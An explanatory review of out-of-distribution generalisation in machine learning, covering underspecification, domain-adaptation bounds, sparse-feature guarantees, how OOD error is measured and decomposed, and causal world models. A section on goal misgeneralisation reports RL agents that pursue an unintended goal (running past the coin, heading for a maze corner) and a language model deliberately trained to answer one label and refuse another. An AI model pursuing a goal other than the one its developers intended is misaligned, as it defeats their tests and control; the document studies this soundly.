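Two models that give identical outputs on every input can differ in what they learn next. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. When the larger network was trained further, it reached a different solution with the same loss, and after fine-tuning the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy.

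### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already found a similar problem in practical systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record analysis, they varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. Performance on ordinary held-out data stayed the same, but results varied from model to model on "stress tests", which test behaviour that matters in practice and that the ordinary evaluation doesn't cover.

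They distinguish this from what they call structural failure, where a model does better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Like the rulers, the marks were a useful clue on the ordinary test. The red pixel, by contrast, carries no information about cats and dogs. A network could ignore it without losing accuracy on familiar data, so in a case like this there is no trade-off between that accuracy and better behaviour elsewhere.

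Comparing models trained with different seeds can reveal underspecification, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the data determined their behaviour. In the two-feature example, training with weights that started at zero always led to the same wrong compromise between the features.

### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

If the data cannot choose between two rules, a guarantee has to rest on some further assumption. The oldest approach assumes that the new distribution is close to the old one in a particular sense. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this type for rules that sort inputs into two classes. Let H be the set of rules that a method can learn, P the training distribution and Q the new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

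R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m] + λ.

| Term | What it is | What estimating it requires |
|---|---|---|
| R_P(h) | the rule's error on the training distribution | labelled data from P |
| ½D | the largest difference between P and Q in how often two rules in H disagree, as estimated from samples | unlabelled inputs from both |
| The square-root term | an allowance for error in that estimate, given m inputs from each distribution | m and d only |
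| λ | the lowest combined error, R_P + R_Q, of any single rule in H | labelled data from both |

The quantity d is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexible the rules are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way.

The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the rule with the lowest combined error on P and Q. On Q, the error of h exceeds that of h* by at most the rate at which the two rules disagree. They disagree on Q at most ½D more often than on P (leaving aside the error in estimating D). On P, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*) of the time. Adding these terms to the error of h* on Q gives R_P(h) + ½D + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on P and Q.

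The term λ is the main obstacle. If it is large, no rule in H does well on both distributions, and training on P cannot be expected to help with Q. But measuring λ requires correct answers from Q, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary. Ben-David and colleagues instead assume that λ is small, which is often reasonable.

In the pixel example λ is zero, because the cat rule is perfect with either colour. But the cat rule and the XOR rule always agree when the pixel is red and always disagree when it is yellow. If H contains both, ½D has its maximum value of 1, so the bound shows only that the error is at most 1, which is true of any rule. No bound that covers every rule in H could be tighter here, because the XOR rule has an error of 0 on P and 1 on Q. Aaronson and colleagues object that this makes the bound vacuous in cases where generalisation seems easy, such as when a single irrelevant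 pixel changes colour.

The VC dimension d also causes difficulty for modern networks, because it grows with the number of parameters. If d is one million and there are a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the square-root term alone is more than 20, although no error rate can exceed 1.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind. By their account, 22 contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new distribution, and none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. They adapted four bounds to neural networks and calculated them for digit recognition and X-ray classification. All four came out above 1, even under favourable conditions, with a covariate shift in which every new input could also have occurred in training.

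Some guarantees became informative when Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to make a better initial guess at the network's weights. So useful guarantees are possible under these conditions, but Breitholtz and Johansson point out that no statistical test can verify covariate shift.

Perhaps a cleverer method could manage with fewer assumptions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits on this. They considered methods that have labelled data from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and examined three assumptions:

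- the inputs from P and Q are similar
- some rule in H has a low error on both
- the shift is a covariate shift.

Without either of the first two, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success for any method.

The pixel example shows why similarity matters. A cat is still a cat when the pixel turns yellow, so there is a covariate shift, and one rule is perfect on both distributions. But in a second world, the correct label could flip with the pixel's colour. The second and third assumptions would hold there too, and the labelled photographs with red pixels and the unlabelled ones with yellow pixels would be the same as in the first world. Any method would therefore give the same answers in both worlds and be wrong in at least one.

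Ben David and colleagues also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. They found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, yet the remedy greatly improves results on one and makes them much worse on the other.

The amount of data needed can be a problem even when the assumptions hold. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that the amount of unlabelled data required may be prohibitively large. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, the total needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. However, most of that data can be unlabelled, which is cheaper to collect.

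### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues start from a different assumption, that the true rule depends on only a few features of the input. Suppose that each input has n features and that the true rule f uses at most k of them. The method considers only rules that also use at most k, and d is now the VC dimension of the rules available for any given k features. Their theorem requires a training set of size

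m ≥ C · [(d + k log n)/ε] · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant, so apart from a logarithmic factor the size is of order (d + k log n)/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule h that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most ε on P. It also has an error of at most ε on every distribution Q that matches P on the features that f or h uses. All the other features can change in any way at all.

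The formula includes the k log n term because we don't know in advance which features matter. The term is surprisingly small even when there are many features. With a million features and k = 10, it is about 138, and doubling the number of features adds only about 7.

The proof adds one step to the standard result for in-distribution error. Whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, the two rules disagree equally often under both.

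Because an exact match is a strong requirement, Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for partial overlap. Any event defined by the relevant features that has probability at least ε under Q must have at least r times that probability under P. The required number of training examples then grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. If something common in the new setting had no chance of occurring in training, r is zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

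In the pixel example, we can treat "cat or dog" as one feature and the pixel's colour as another. If the network learned the cat rule, neither it nor the true rule uses the pixel, so the pixel can turn yellow without affecting the guarantee. If the network learned the XOR rule, the relevant features include the pixel's colour, which was always red in training and is now always yellow. The condition then fails, as it should, because the XOR rule is now always wrong. P and Q match on the features of the true rule in both cases, so matching on those features alone would not be enough.

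If we allow only rules that use one feature, the XOR rule is excluded and only the cat rule fits. The same restriction favours "green" over "grue", because the grue rule has to use the date as well as the type of stone. The restriction doesn't help when two features are perfectly correlated in training, as in the two-feature example, because a rule using either one fits the data. In that case the theorem's condition fails because the joint distribution changes, even if each feature's distribution stays the same.

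Goodman's objection applies to features as well as words. Suppose we describe each photograph by the pixel's colour, y, and by z = x XOR y. The XOR rule then uses one feature, z, while the cat rule needs two, because x = z XOR y. Aaronson and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the world comes to us already divided into privileged features, such as sights and sounds. This is plausible for many human concepts but less clear for a photograph, where "cat" is not a feature we can read off directly and a rule for recognising cats may depend on thousands of pixels.

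The theorem also extends to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. However, the XOR rule depends on only one such sum, x + y. It gives 1 if the sum is 1, and 0 if the sum is 0 or 2. By this measure it is as simple as the cat rule, unless we also restrict what a rule can do with the sum, for instance by allowing only one threshold. Without such a restriction, the theorem is still true, but preferring simple rules no longer picks out the right one.

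The theorem is also hard to use in practice, because checking its condition requires knowing which features the true rule uses, and usually nobody does. And if no available rule is perfect on both distributions, the guarantee includes λ again.

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on US census data. They trained models on 81,451 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of them not obviously relevant to income, and a penalty on each model's weights controlled how many columns it used. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for higher and lower earners.

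| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns performed almost identically in California but differed by more than nine points in Texas. Using very few columns also worked poorly. The denser models relied on columns whose distributions differed more between the states, which fits the theory. But Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns their joint distribution. They also don't know which columns the true rule would use. They describe the result as an association between sparsity and performance in Texas.

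With labelled data from several states, one could look for features whose relation to income stays the same everywhere. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, identified what this approach must assume. They call a feature informative if its values differ between classes in every training setting, and measure its variation by how much its distribution within a class differs between settings. Their guarantee requires that informative features with little variation across the training settings also have little variation across all the others. An "expansion function" limits how large the variation can become for a given amount of variation in training, and this limit must be zero when the variation in training is zero.

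This requirement can also fail. Suppose the digit 0 appears on a red background and 1 on a blue one in every training setting, and the colours are swapped everywhere else. Colour is then informative and perfectly stable across the training settings, but it isn't stable once the other settings are included, so no expansion function can exist. Ye and colleagues observe that one can't even tell from the training data whether the task is to classify digits or colours.

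### Choosing the features

In practice, people often supply the missing assumption when they decide how to present the data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the sine function in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. Between −π and π, a degree-nine polynomial follows the sine curve to within about 1%, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is almost 800.

Two otherwise identical networks were trained on the sine curve between −π and π, one with x as input and the other with sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% in that range (as a percentage of the average size of the correct values). When tested from π to 3π, the network that received x had an error of 155.9%, while the other still had an error of 0.3%.

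Giving the network sin x as an input effectively supplies the answer, because that choice assumes the pattern repeats. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network would have been wrong by 99.8% outside the training range, and data from inside the range would have shown little sign of this.

The same thing happened with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data. Its error outside the range fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when it received the sine and cosine columns, with no change to its weights. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, seems to have an assumption of its own, since its forecasts stayed within 9.5% of the sine curve even when the data came from the polynomial.

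Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well data from inside the range can distinguish two processes. Suppose the processes differ there by a typical amount e, and the measurements contain random noise of size σ. With n measurements, any method's chance of identifying the right process, in whichever of the two cases it handles worse, is at most Φ(√n · e/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals ½ at zero. If e is 1% of σ, the limit is 52% with 100 measurements and 94% with 100,000. More data can therefore help if the processes differ even slightly inside the range. For the cat and XOR rules e is exactly zero, so the limit stays at 50% for any number of photographs with red pixels. A few observations from just outside the range may be much more useful, because the processes begin to diverge there.

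A model can have the right features and still fail to extend the pattern to new inputs. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2, then tested them for x between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both x and the output turns x² into a straight line. A straight-line fit to the transformed data had an error of 3.2% on the new range. A neural network trained on the same transformed data did not continue the line, and its error was 83.3%.

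## What does out-of-distribution error measure?

A model has a separate out-of-distribution error for every test distribution, and these can differ greatly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, give a good example. They fine-tuned language models on 128 examples from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They then tested the models on seven other collections that pose the same kind of question. These are the results for OPT 30B, an older model from Meta:

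| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% |
| MNLI | 86.0% |
| SciTail | 76.8% |
| RTE | 70.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% |
| ANLI | 53.0% |
| WNLI | 52.0% |
| PAWS | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Someone who had tested the model only on MNLI would think it generalised well, whereas testing it only on PAWS would suggest it had learned nothing of general use.

Perhaps some models are simply better at generalising, in which case one unfamiliar test could stand in for the rest. To check this, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. They asked whether a model that did better on one unfamiliar set than its SNLI or MNLI accuracy predicted also did better than predicted on another. Sometimes it did, and sometimes the relationship was negative. The same two test sets could even go together for one model and in opposite directions for another. (They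 studied only this one task, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets before.)

A single task can also yield several tests. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) splits one program-writing task in five ways. In one split, the training programs have up to four lines and the test programs have five. In another, only the test programs mix two groups of operations. In the other three, the test programs reverse the usual order of operations, combine an operation with others for the first time, or use an operation with new functions.

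The informal essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* objects that the division into "in" and "out of" distribution is too coarse, because it matters how far the test data are from the training distribution and in what way they differ. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that it is hard for one model to handle all shifts at once, even when each is manageable on its own.

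### New inputs and broken correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds of shift. They assume that some features of an input determine the answer and the rest are irrelevant. In diversity shift, irrelevant features take values that occur in only one of the two distributions, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches. In correlation shift, irrelevant features take values that occur in both, but their link with the answer changes, as when two digits swap colours.

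Let z stand for the irrelevant features, p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in the test. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one distribution and T the set of values that occur in both. The two measures are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz,

and both run from 0 to 1.

In the invented hospital from earlier, half the lesions are malignant, and a ruler appears beside 80% of the malignant ones and 10% of the benign ones. Suppose that half the lesions at a second clinic are also malignant, but a ruler appears beside 20% of the malignant ones and 90% of the benign ones. Both places have photographs with and without rulers, so the diversity shift is zero. But a photograph with a ruler has an 89% chance of showing cancer at the hospital and an 18% chance at the clinic, while a photograph without one has an 18%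 chance at the hospital and an 89% chance at the clinic. The correlation shift is about 0.70. If the clinic instead put a blue sticker in every picture, and the hospital never used stickers, then for that feature the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

Correlation shift tests for shortcuts more directly, because it breaks the link that a shortcut relies on while leaving everything else familiar. Diversity shift mostly tests whether a model can extend what it learned to a new kind of input. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two small examples. In the first, the output is cos(x1) · cos(x2), and the training data have a large hole in the middle. No feature is misleading, but the model has to guess the shape of the function inside the hole. In the second, the output is cos(x), but another feature always equals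 the output in training, so a model can copy that feature instead, much as in the earlier two-feature example.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also cut holes of the first kind in 40 tables of real data. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy in the holes than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The difference probably reflects how well smooth curves fill gaps and has little to do with shortcuts.

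The two kinds of shift can be hard to see. ImageNet-V2 is a set of photographs collected to match the ImageNet collection, and people can barely tell the two apart. Ye and colleagues still estimated a noticeable correlation shift between them, using features that a network had learned to tell the collections apart. They also compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed to improve out-of-distribution performance. Most of these methods beat ordinary training on no more than one kind of shift.

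### Where a drop in accuracy comes from

Accuracy on a given test distribution can fall for several reasons. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to separate three of them. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when the correct answers follow the training distribution P, and R_Q(x) the same when they follow the new distribution Q. The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, in which the probability of x is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The increase in error from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

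| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| E_S[R_P(x)] − E_P[R_P(x)] | hard but familiar inputs have become more common |
| E_S[R_Q(x) − R_P(x)] | the rule linking inputs to answers has changed |
| E_Q[R_Q(x)] − E_S[R_Q(x)] | the model does badly on inputs it rarely or never saw |

The sum is exact because the intermediate quantities cancel. Nobody has samples from S, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to guess whether an input came from the training or the test distribution. They then give more weight to training inputs that look like test inputs, and to test inputs that look like training inputs.

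In one of their examples, a model learned to predict from census data whether people in West Virginia had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed rule, 0.8 to familiar but harder cases and 1.4 to unfamiliar ones. The rule changed because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. Marylanders tend to be more educated, so people who looked identical in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. In another example, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under. The method attributed almost the whole drop on the general population to unfamiliar cases, and collecting data on older people helped.

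A large drop may therefore have little to do with shortcuts. Suppose that a skin classifier is 95% accurate at the hospital that trained it and 80% accurate at a specialist clinic. Other doctors send the clinic only difficult cases, and the (invented) figures are as follows:

| Type of lesion | Share at hospital | Error at hospital | Share at clinic | Error at clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 80% | 2% | 0% | – |
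| Borderline | 20% | 17% | 90% | 18% |
| Rare type | 0% | – | 10% | 38% |

Only borderline lesions occur in both places, so they make up all of the shared distribution (assuming their mix is the same in both). The first term is 17 − 5 = 12 points, the second is 18 − 17 = 1 and the third is 20 − 18 = 2. The model is almost as good on borderline lesions at the clinic as it was at the hospital, so the fall of 15 points gives little reason to think some clue has stopped working. A model that judged lesions exactly as an expert does could show the same fall.

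Terms other than the second can also reveal a shortcut. The rule "malignant if there is a ruler" scores 85% at the first hospital and 50% at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler. If a lesion's appearance determines the diagnosis, this is a covariate shift, and the second term is zero when x is the whole photograph. The formula then assigns 2 of the 35 points to the first term and 33 to the third, because benign lesions with rulers were rare at the hospital. If x records only whether there is a ruler, the three terms are about −4, 39 and 0. The model, the photographs and the drop are the same in both calculations, so the breakdown depends on how we choose to describe the inputs.

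Cai and colleagues found something similar in satellite images. An ordinary network lost about 7.4 points of accuracy on newer images, almost none of it from a changed rule. A network trained to make old and new images look alike in its internal features lost about 7 points, of which 5.3 came from a changed rule. The training had made the features look alike, but the same features now went with different answers in the two sets.

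The method needs labelled data from both distributions and some overlap between them. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a more detailed breakdown, but this also requires overlap, and text or images must first be reduced to a few features.

### The task and the data

Suppose we want a model that can read a program and describe how it will run. If all the examples are in Python, a random split tests whether the model can handle Python programs like those it has seen. A more demanding test would use examples as different as possible from the training data but still within the task, such as Java programs for a model trained on Python. We could also train on Python and C++, add Lisp to the validation set (the examples used for adjusting a model's settings), and keep Java for the final test. Such a test detects overfitting to the distribution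 that the training data came from, while an ordinary test set detects only overfitting to the particular sample.

Whether Java belongs to the task depends on what the model is for, not on the data, so the people who build or use the model have to decide. If they need it only for Python, a failure on Java doesn't matter, and a better test would be Python code in a very different style that does very different things. They should decide before they see the results, because otherwise a developer whose model fails on Java can always say that Java was never part of the task.

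*CoDet-M4* (2025) took programs that detect whether code was written by a person or a language model and tested them on five programming languages that were not in the training data. All but the simplest baseline got worse. One older type of classifier was right only 36% of the time. About half the samples were human-written, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A classifier that had learned nothing useful about the new languages would not usually score that far below chance. Some feature that indicated machine-written code in the training languages may have indicated human-written code in the new ones.

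Such a test set is close to single-use. Suppose that 20 versions of a model would all score 80% on Java in the long run, and that the test has 400 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of two points, so the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average if their errors are independent. Reporting that version's score would overstate its ability. If the versions really differ, repeated selection will also favour those that happen to suit Java, and a good score will no longer be evidence about other languages. Java has then become part of the validation set. It helps to keep several unfamiliar test sets in reserve and use each sparingly.

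This is hard to avoid even in careful research. In the *OoD-Bench* comparison, Ye and colleagues used data from the test distribution to choose between models for two of their data sets, including the coloured digits. They note that researchers haven't agreed on how to make this choice. Data from the training distribution would have been a poor guide for the digits, since it favours models that use colour.

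### Other reasons for success and failure

A model may do well on an apparently unfamiliar test because its training covered more than the tester realised. *SynthCoder* (2025) reports that extra training on code completion improved results in C#, a language absent from that extra training. One model went from 61.9% to 66.6% exact matches. But a model that already gets 61.9% right has almost certainly seen a lot of C# in its original training, so the test was unfamiliar only relative to the last stage. (Finding out what a model has already seen is a difficult problem in itself.)

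The test may also be so easy that models do well whether or not they understand the subject. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the test allows. Luck also matters when a test has few questions. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, but if 50 people guess, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

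A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with whether it captures the world. It may know the answer but give it in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. If it also fails familiar questions put into the new format, the format is probably the problem. A question may have two defensible answers when the answer key lists only one. Or the task may be impossible for anyone, such as identifying an object in a photograph that is too blurred. Reading the failed answers and giving the same test to people can expose many of these cases.

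### Capable agents with the wrong goal

A model can also fail a fair test while its knowledge of how things work is largely intact. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right.

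When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation rather than a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

They define the difference formally. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward on the new distribution but its path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of arbitrary ones. They could calculate this only in a small grid world. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path where the agent got stuck after its starting point changed.

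"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so this is another case of non-identifiability. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in a setting that doesn't distinguish two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents behaved much better when just 2% of training levels distinguished the two goals by placing the coin at random. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

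Finding out which goal an agent has learned takes further tests. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times. The researchers also had to rule out luck, because an agent that ignores coins will sometimes bump into one. They estimated how often by counting hits on an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the far right missed it slightly less often than an agent ignoring it would, so they did not ignore it completely.

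CoinRun doesn't settle whether an agent that runs past a coin knows the coin is there. The part of the system that estimates future rewards gave almost the same output with and without a visible coin, so the agent may never have learned to pay attention to coins, which would be a kind of ignorance.

A second experiment gives a clearer answer. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these networks and found 11 channels (grids of internal activity) that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced this activity with activity from another maze, then checked the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and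 the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a location they chose by raising one activation out of 32,768.

So the network contained usable information about the cheese, even though it sometimes went elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close. A test score would have combined going to the cheese and going to the corner into one number.

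*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a check that doesn't require looking inside the network. Besides scoring agents on the intended goal, the researchers scored them on the goal they suspected the agents of pursuing, and on levels where both goals lead to the same behaviour. An agent that does well on both extra scores but badly on the intended goal has probably kept its abilities.

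More recent work suggests that such goals can be fairly consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then had them choose between two objects in 276 new pairings. Training had not specified which to choose. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of untested pairs. Agents trained on two goals in succession kept some of their preference for the first.

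These preferences depend on the set-up. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the task was to find lines rather than yellow things. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for yellow, then trained 100 agents from different random seeds in order to measure preferences separately from abilities.

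The distinction is harder to draw for a model that only classifies or predicts. An agent's movements can reveal what it has learned, even when it pursues the wrong goal. A skin classifier that calls every lesion photographed beside a ruler malignant outputs only a label, and we can't tell from its error rate whether it has also learned what cancer looks like.

Language models are somewhere in between. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one that would fail in this way. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. At first the model played each character about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A, and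 it came to play Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's results for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and after further training on 2026 it still failed on 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this. But the A and B questions in the first experiment differed only in their label, so a tester who had only the B score would have concluded that the model knew none of the answers.

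## Would success under many shifts prove that a model has captured the world?

A single unfamiliar test can mislead in either direction, but doing well on a huge variety of them should be much harder without knowing how the subject works. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind make this idea precise. The first depends on the concept of a causal model.

### Mechanisms and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, arrows that run from causes to their direct effects, and a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism gives the variable's probabilities once we know the values of its direct causes. A simple causal model of the skin photographs would be

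disease → appearance → doctor's suspicion → ruler.

An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. If a clinic decides to photograph every lesion with a ruler, suspicion no longer determines whether a ruler appears, but cancer looks the same as before. At the invented hospital from earlier, P(cancer | ruler) is 0.89. But putting a ruler beside a lesion doesn't cause cancer, so P(cancer | do(ruler)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is only 0.5, the share of all lesions that are malignant.

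The correlation between cancer and rulers depends on every mechanism between them, and a change to any of these can break it. A single mechanism is likely to be more stable, because changes elsewhere in the system don't affect it. But some shifts do alter the mechanism of interest. For example, a new type of cancer might look different.

### Searching for stable relations

If mechanisms are stable, one way to find them is to compare several settings and see what stays the same. In 2016, Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed a method that does this, called invariant prediction. It tests whether each set of features has the same relation to the answer in every setting, then keeps only the features shared by all the sets that pass. If the mechanism that produces the answer never changes, the set of the answer's direct causes should pass, so any feature the method keeps is probably one of them.

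The main objection is that the method may keep no features, because when the settings are very alike, almost any set of features passes, including sets with none in common. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph supplies only pixels. Even with such a list, it can discard useful evidence. Cancer causes a lesion's appearance, so a predictor restricted to the causes of cancer would use things like sun exposure and ignore the lesion.

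Invariant risk minimisation, which dates from 2019, learns its own features. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes its model as a representation φ that turns the input into features, followed by a classifier w that turns those features into a prediction. Training reduces the total error across settings, on the condition that the same w is the best possible classifier for those features in every setting. A ruler feature should fail this condition if its best weight differs between hospitals.

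The exact condition is hard to enforce, so in practice the method minimises

Σ_e [R_e(h) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·h) at w = 1)²],

where h is the whole model, R_e is its error in setting e, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce its error in that setting.

Fokoué states that the method recovers the causal features if the settings are diverse enough. The main objection is that this may take an unrealistic number of settings, because each one contributes only one equation (that its slope is zero). Suppose h is a weighted sum of ten features and we have data from three hospitals. Three equations in ten unknown weights usually have infinitely many solutions, some of which rely on rulers, and minimising the training error will favour those. If a spurious correlation is the same in every training setting,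 as with the coloured digits earlier, the penalty doesn't discourage reliance on it.

Fokoué also argues that any algorithm with a general guarantee of out-of-distribution performance must encode causal structure. But his proof defines spurious features as those whose relation to the answer changes in some setting, so predictors using them unsurprisingly fail in some setting. A more informative proof would start from a system's performance and show that the system must have learned a causal model.

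### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a result of this kind. Their agent observes some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on both the decision and the environment. The decision must not affect the environment, as in classification, where calling a lesion malignant does not change the lesion. The best decision must also depend on the environment's probabilities, because otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about them.

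The shifts are what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or swapping yes and no. A shift can affect several variables at once, including ones the agent never observes, and it can hide some of the agent's inputs. It can also be a mixture that applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

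The agent is given the shift that has occurred but gets no further training. (Being given the shift makes the task easier, so any information the agent needs in this case, it also needs when it must infer the shift.) Its regret is the best achievable expected utility minus its own, and a regret bound of δ means that its regret is at most δ under every shift.

If δ is zero, someone who knows the variables and the utility function can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction covers the arrows and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. This works for almost all tasks, except finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes how spread out the outcomes are but not their average.

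Mixtures of situations let us work out probabilities from an agent's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that an agent has to decide whether to remove a lesion without seeing it, and that removal is the better choice if the chance of cancer is above 50%. We want to find p, the chance of cancer if everyone has had heavy sun exposure. We tell the agent that there is a probability q that everyone has had heavy exposure, and that otherwise all the lesions are harmless. The chance of cancer is then q × p. As q rises from zero, the agent should switch from leaving the lesion alone to removing it once q × p passes 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8.

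We can then repeat the procedure with light sun exposure. If the agent now switches at q = 0.833, the chance of cancer is 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so we can infer from the agent's decisions that sun exposure affects cancer, and by how much. (If p were below 0.5, the agent would never switch, and we would have to mix in an intervention that made all the lesions cancerous.) The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes.

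Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version for δ above zero. The bound on the error in each recovered probability then grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. In the example, suppose that removing a cancer gains 1 and removing a harmless lesion loses 1. An agent that switches only at q = 0.65 has a regret of at most 0.04, and we would estimate p as 0.77 instead of 0.8.

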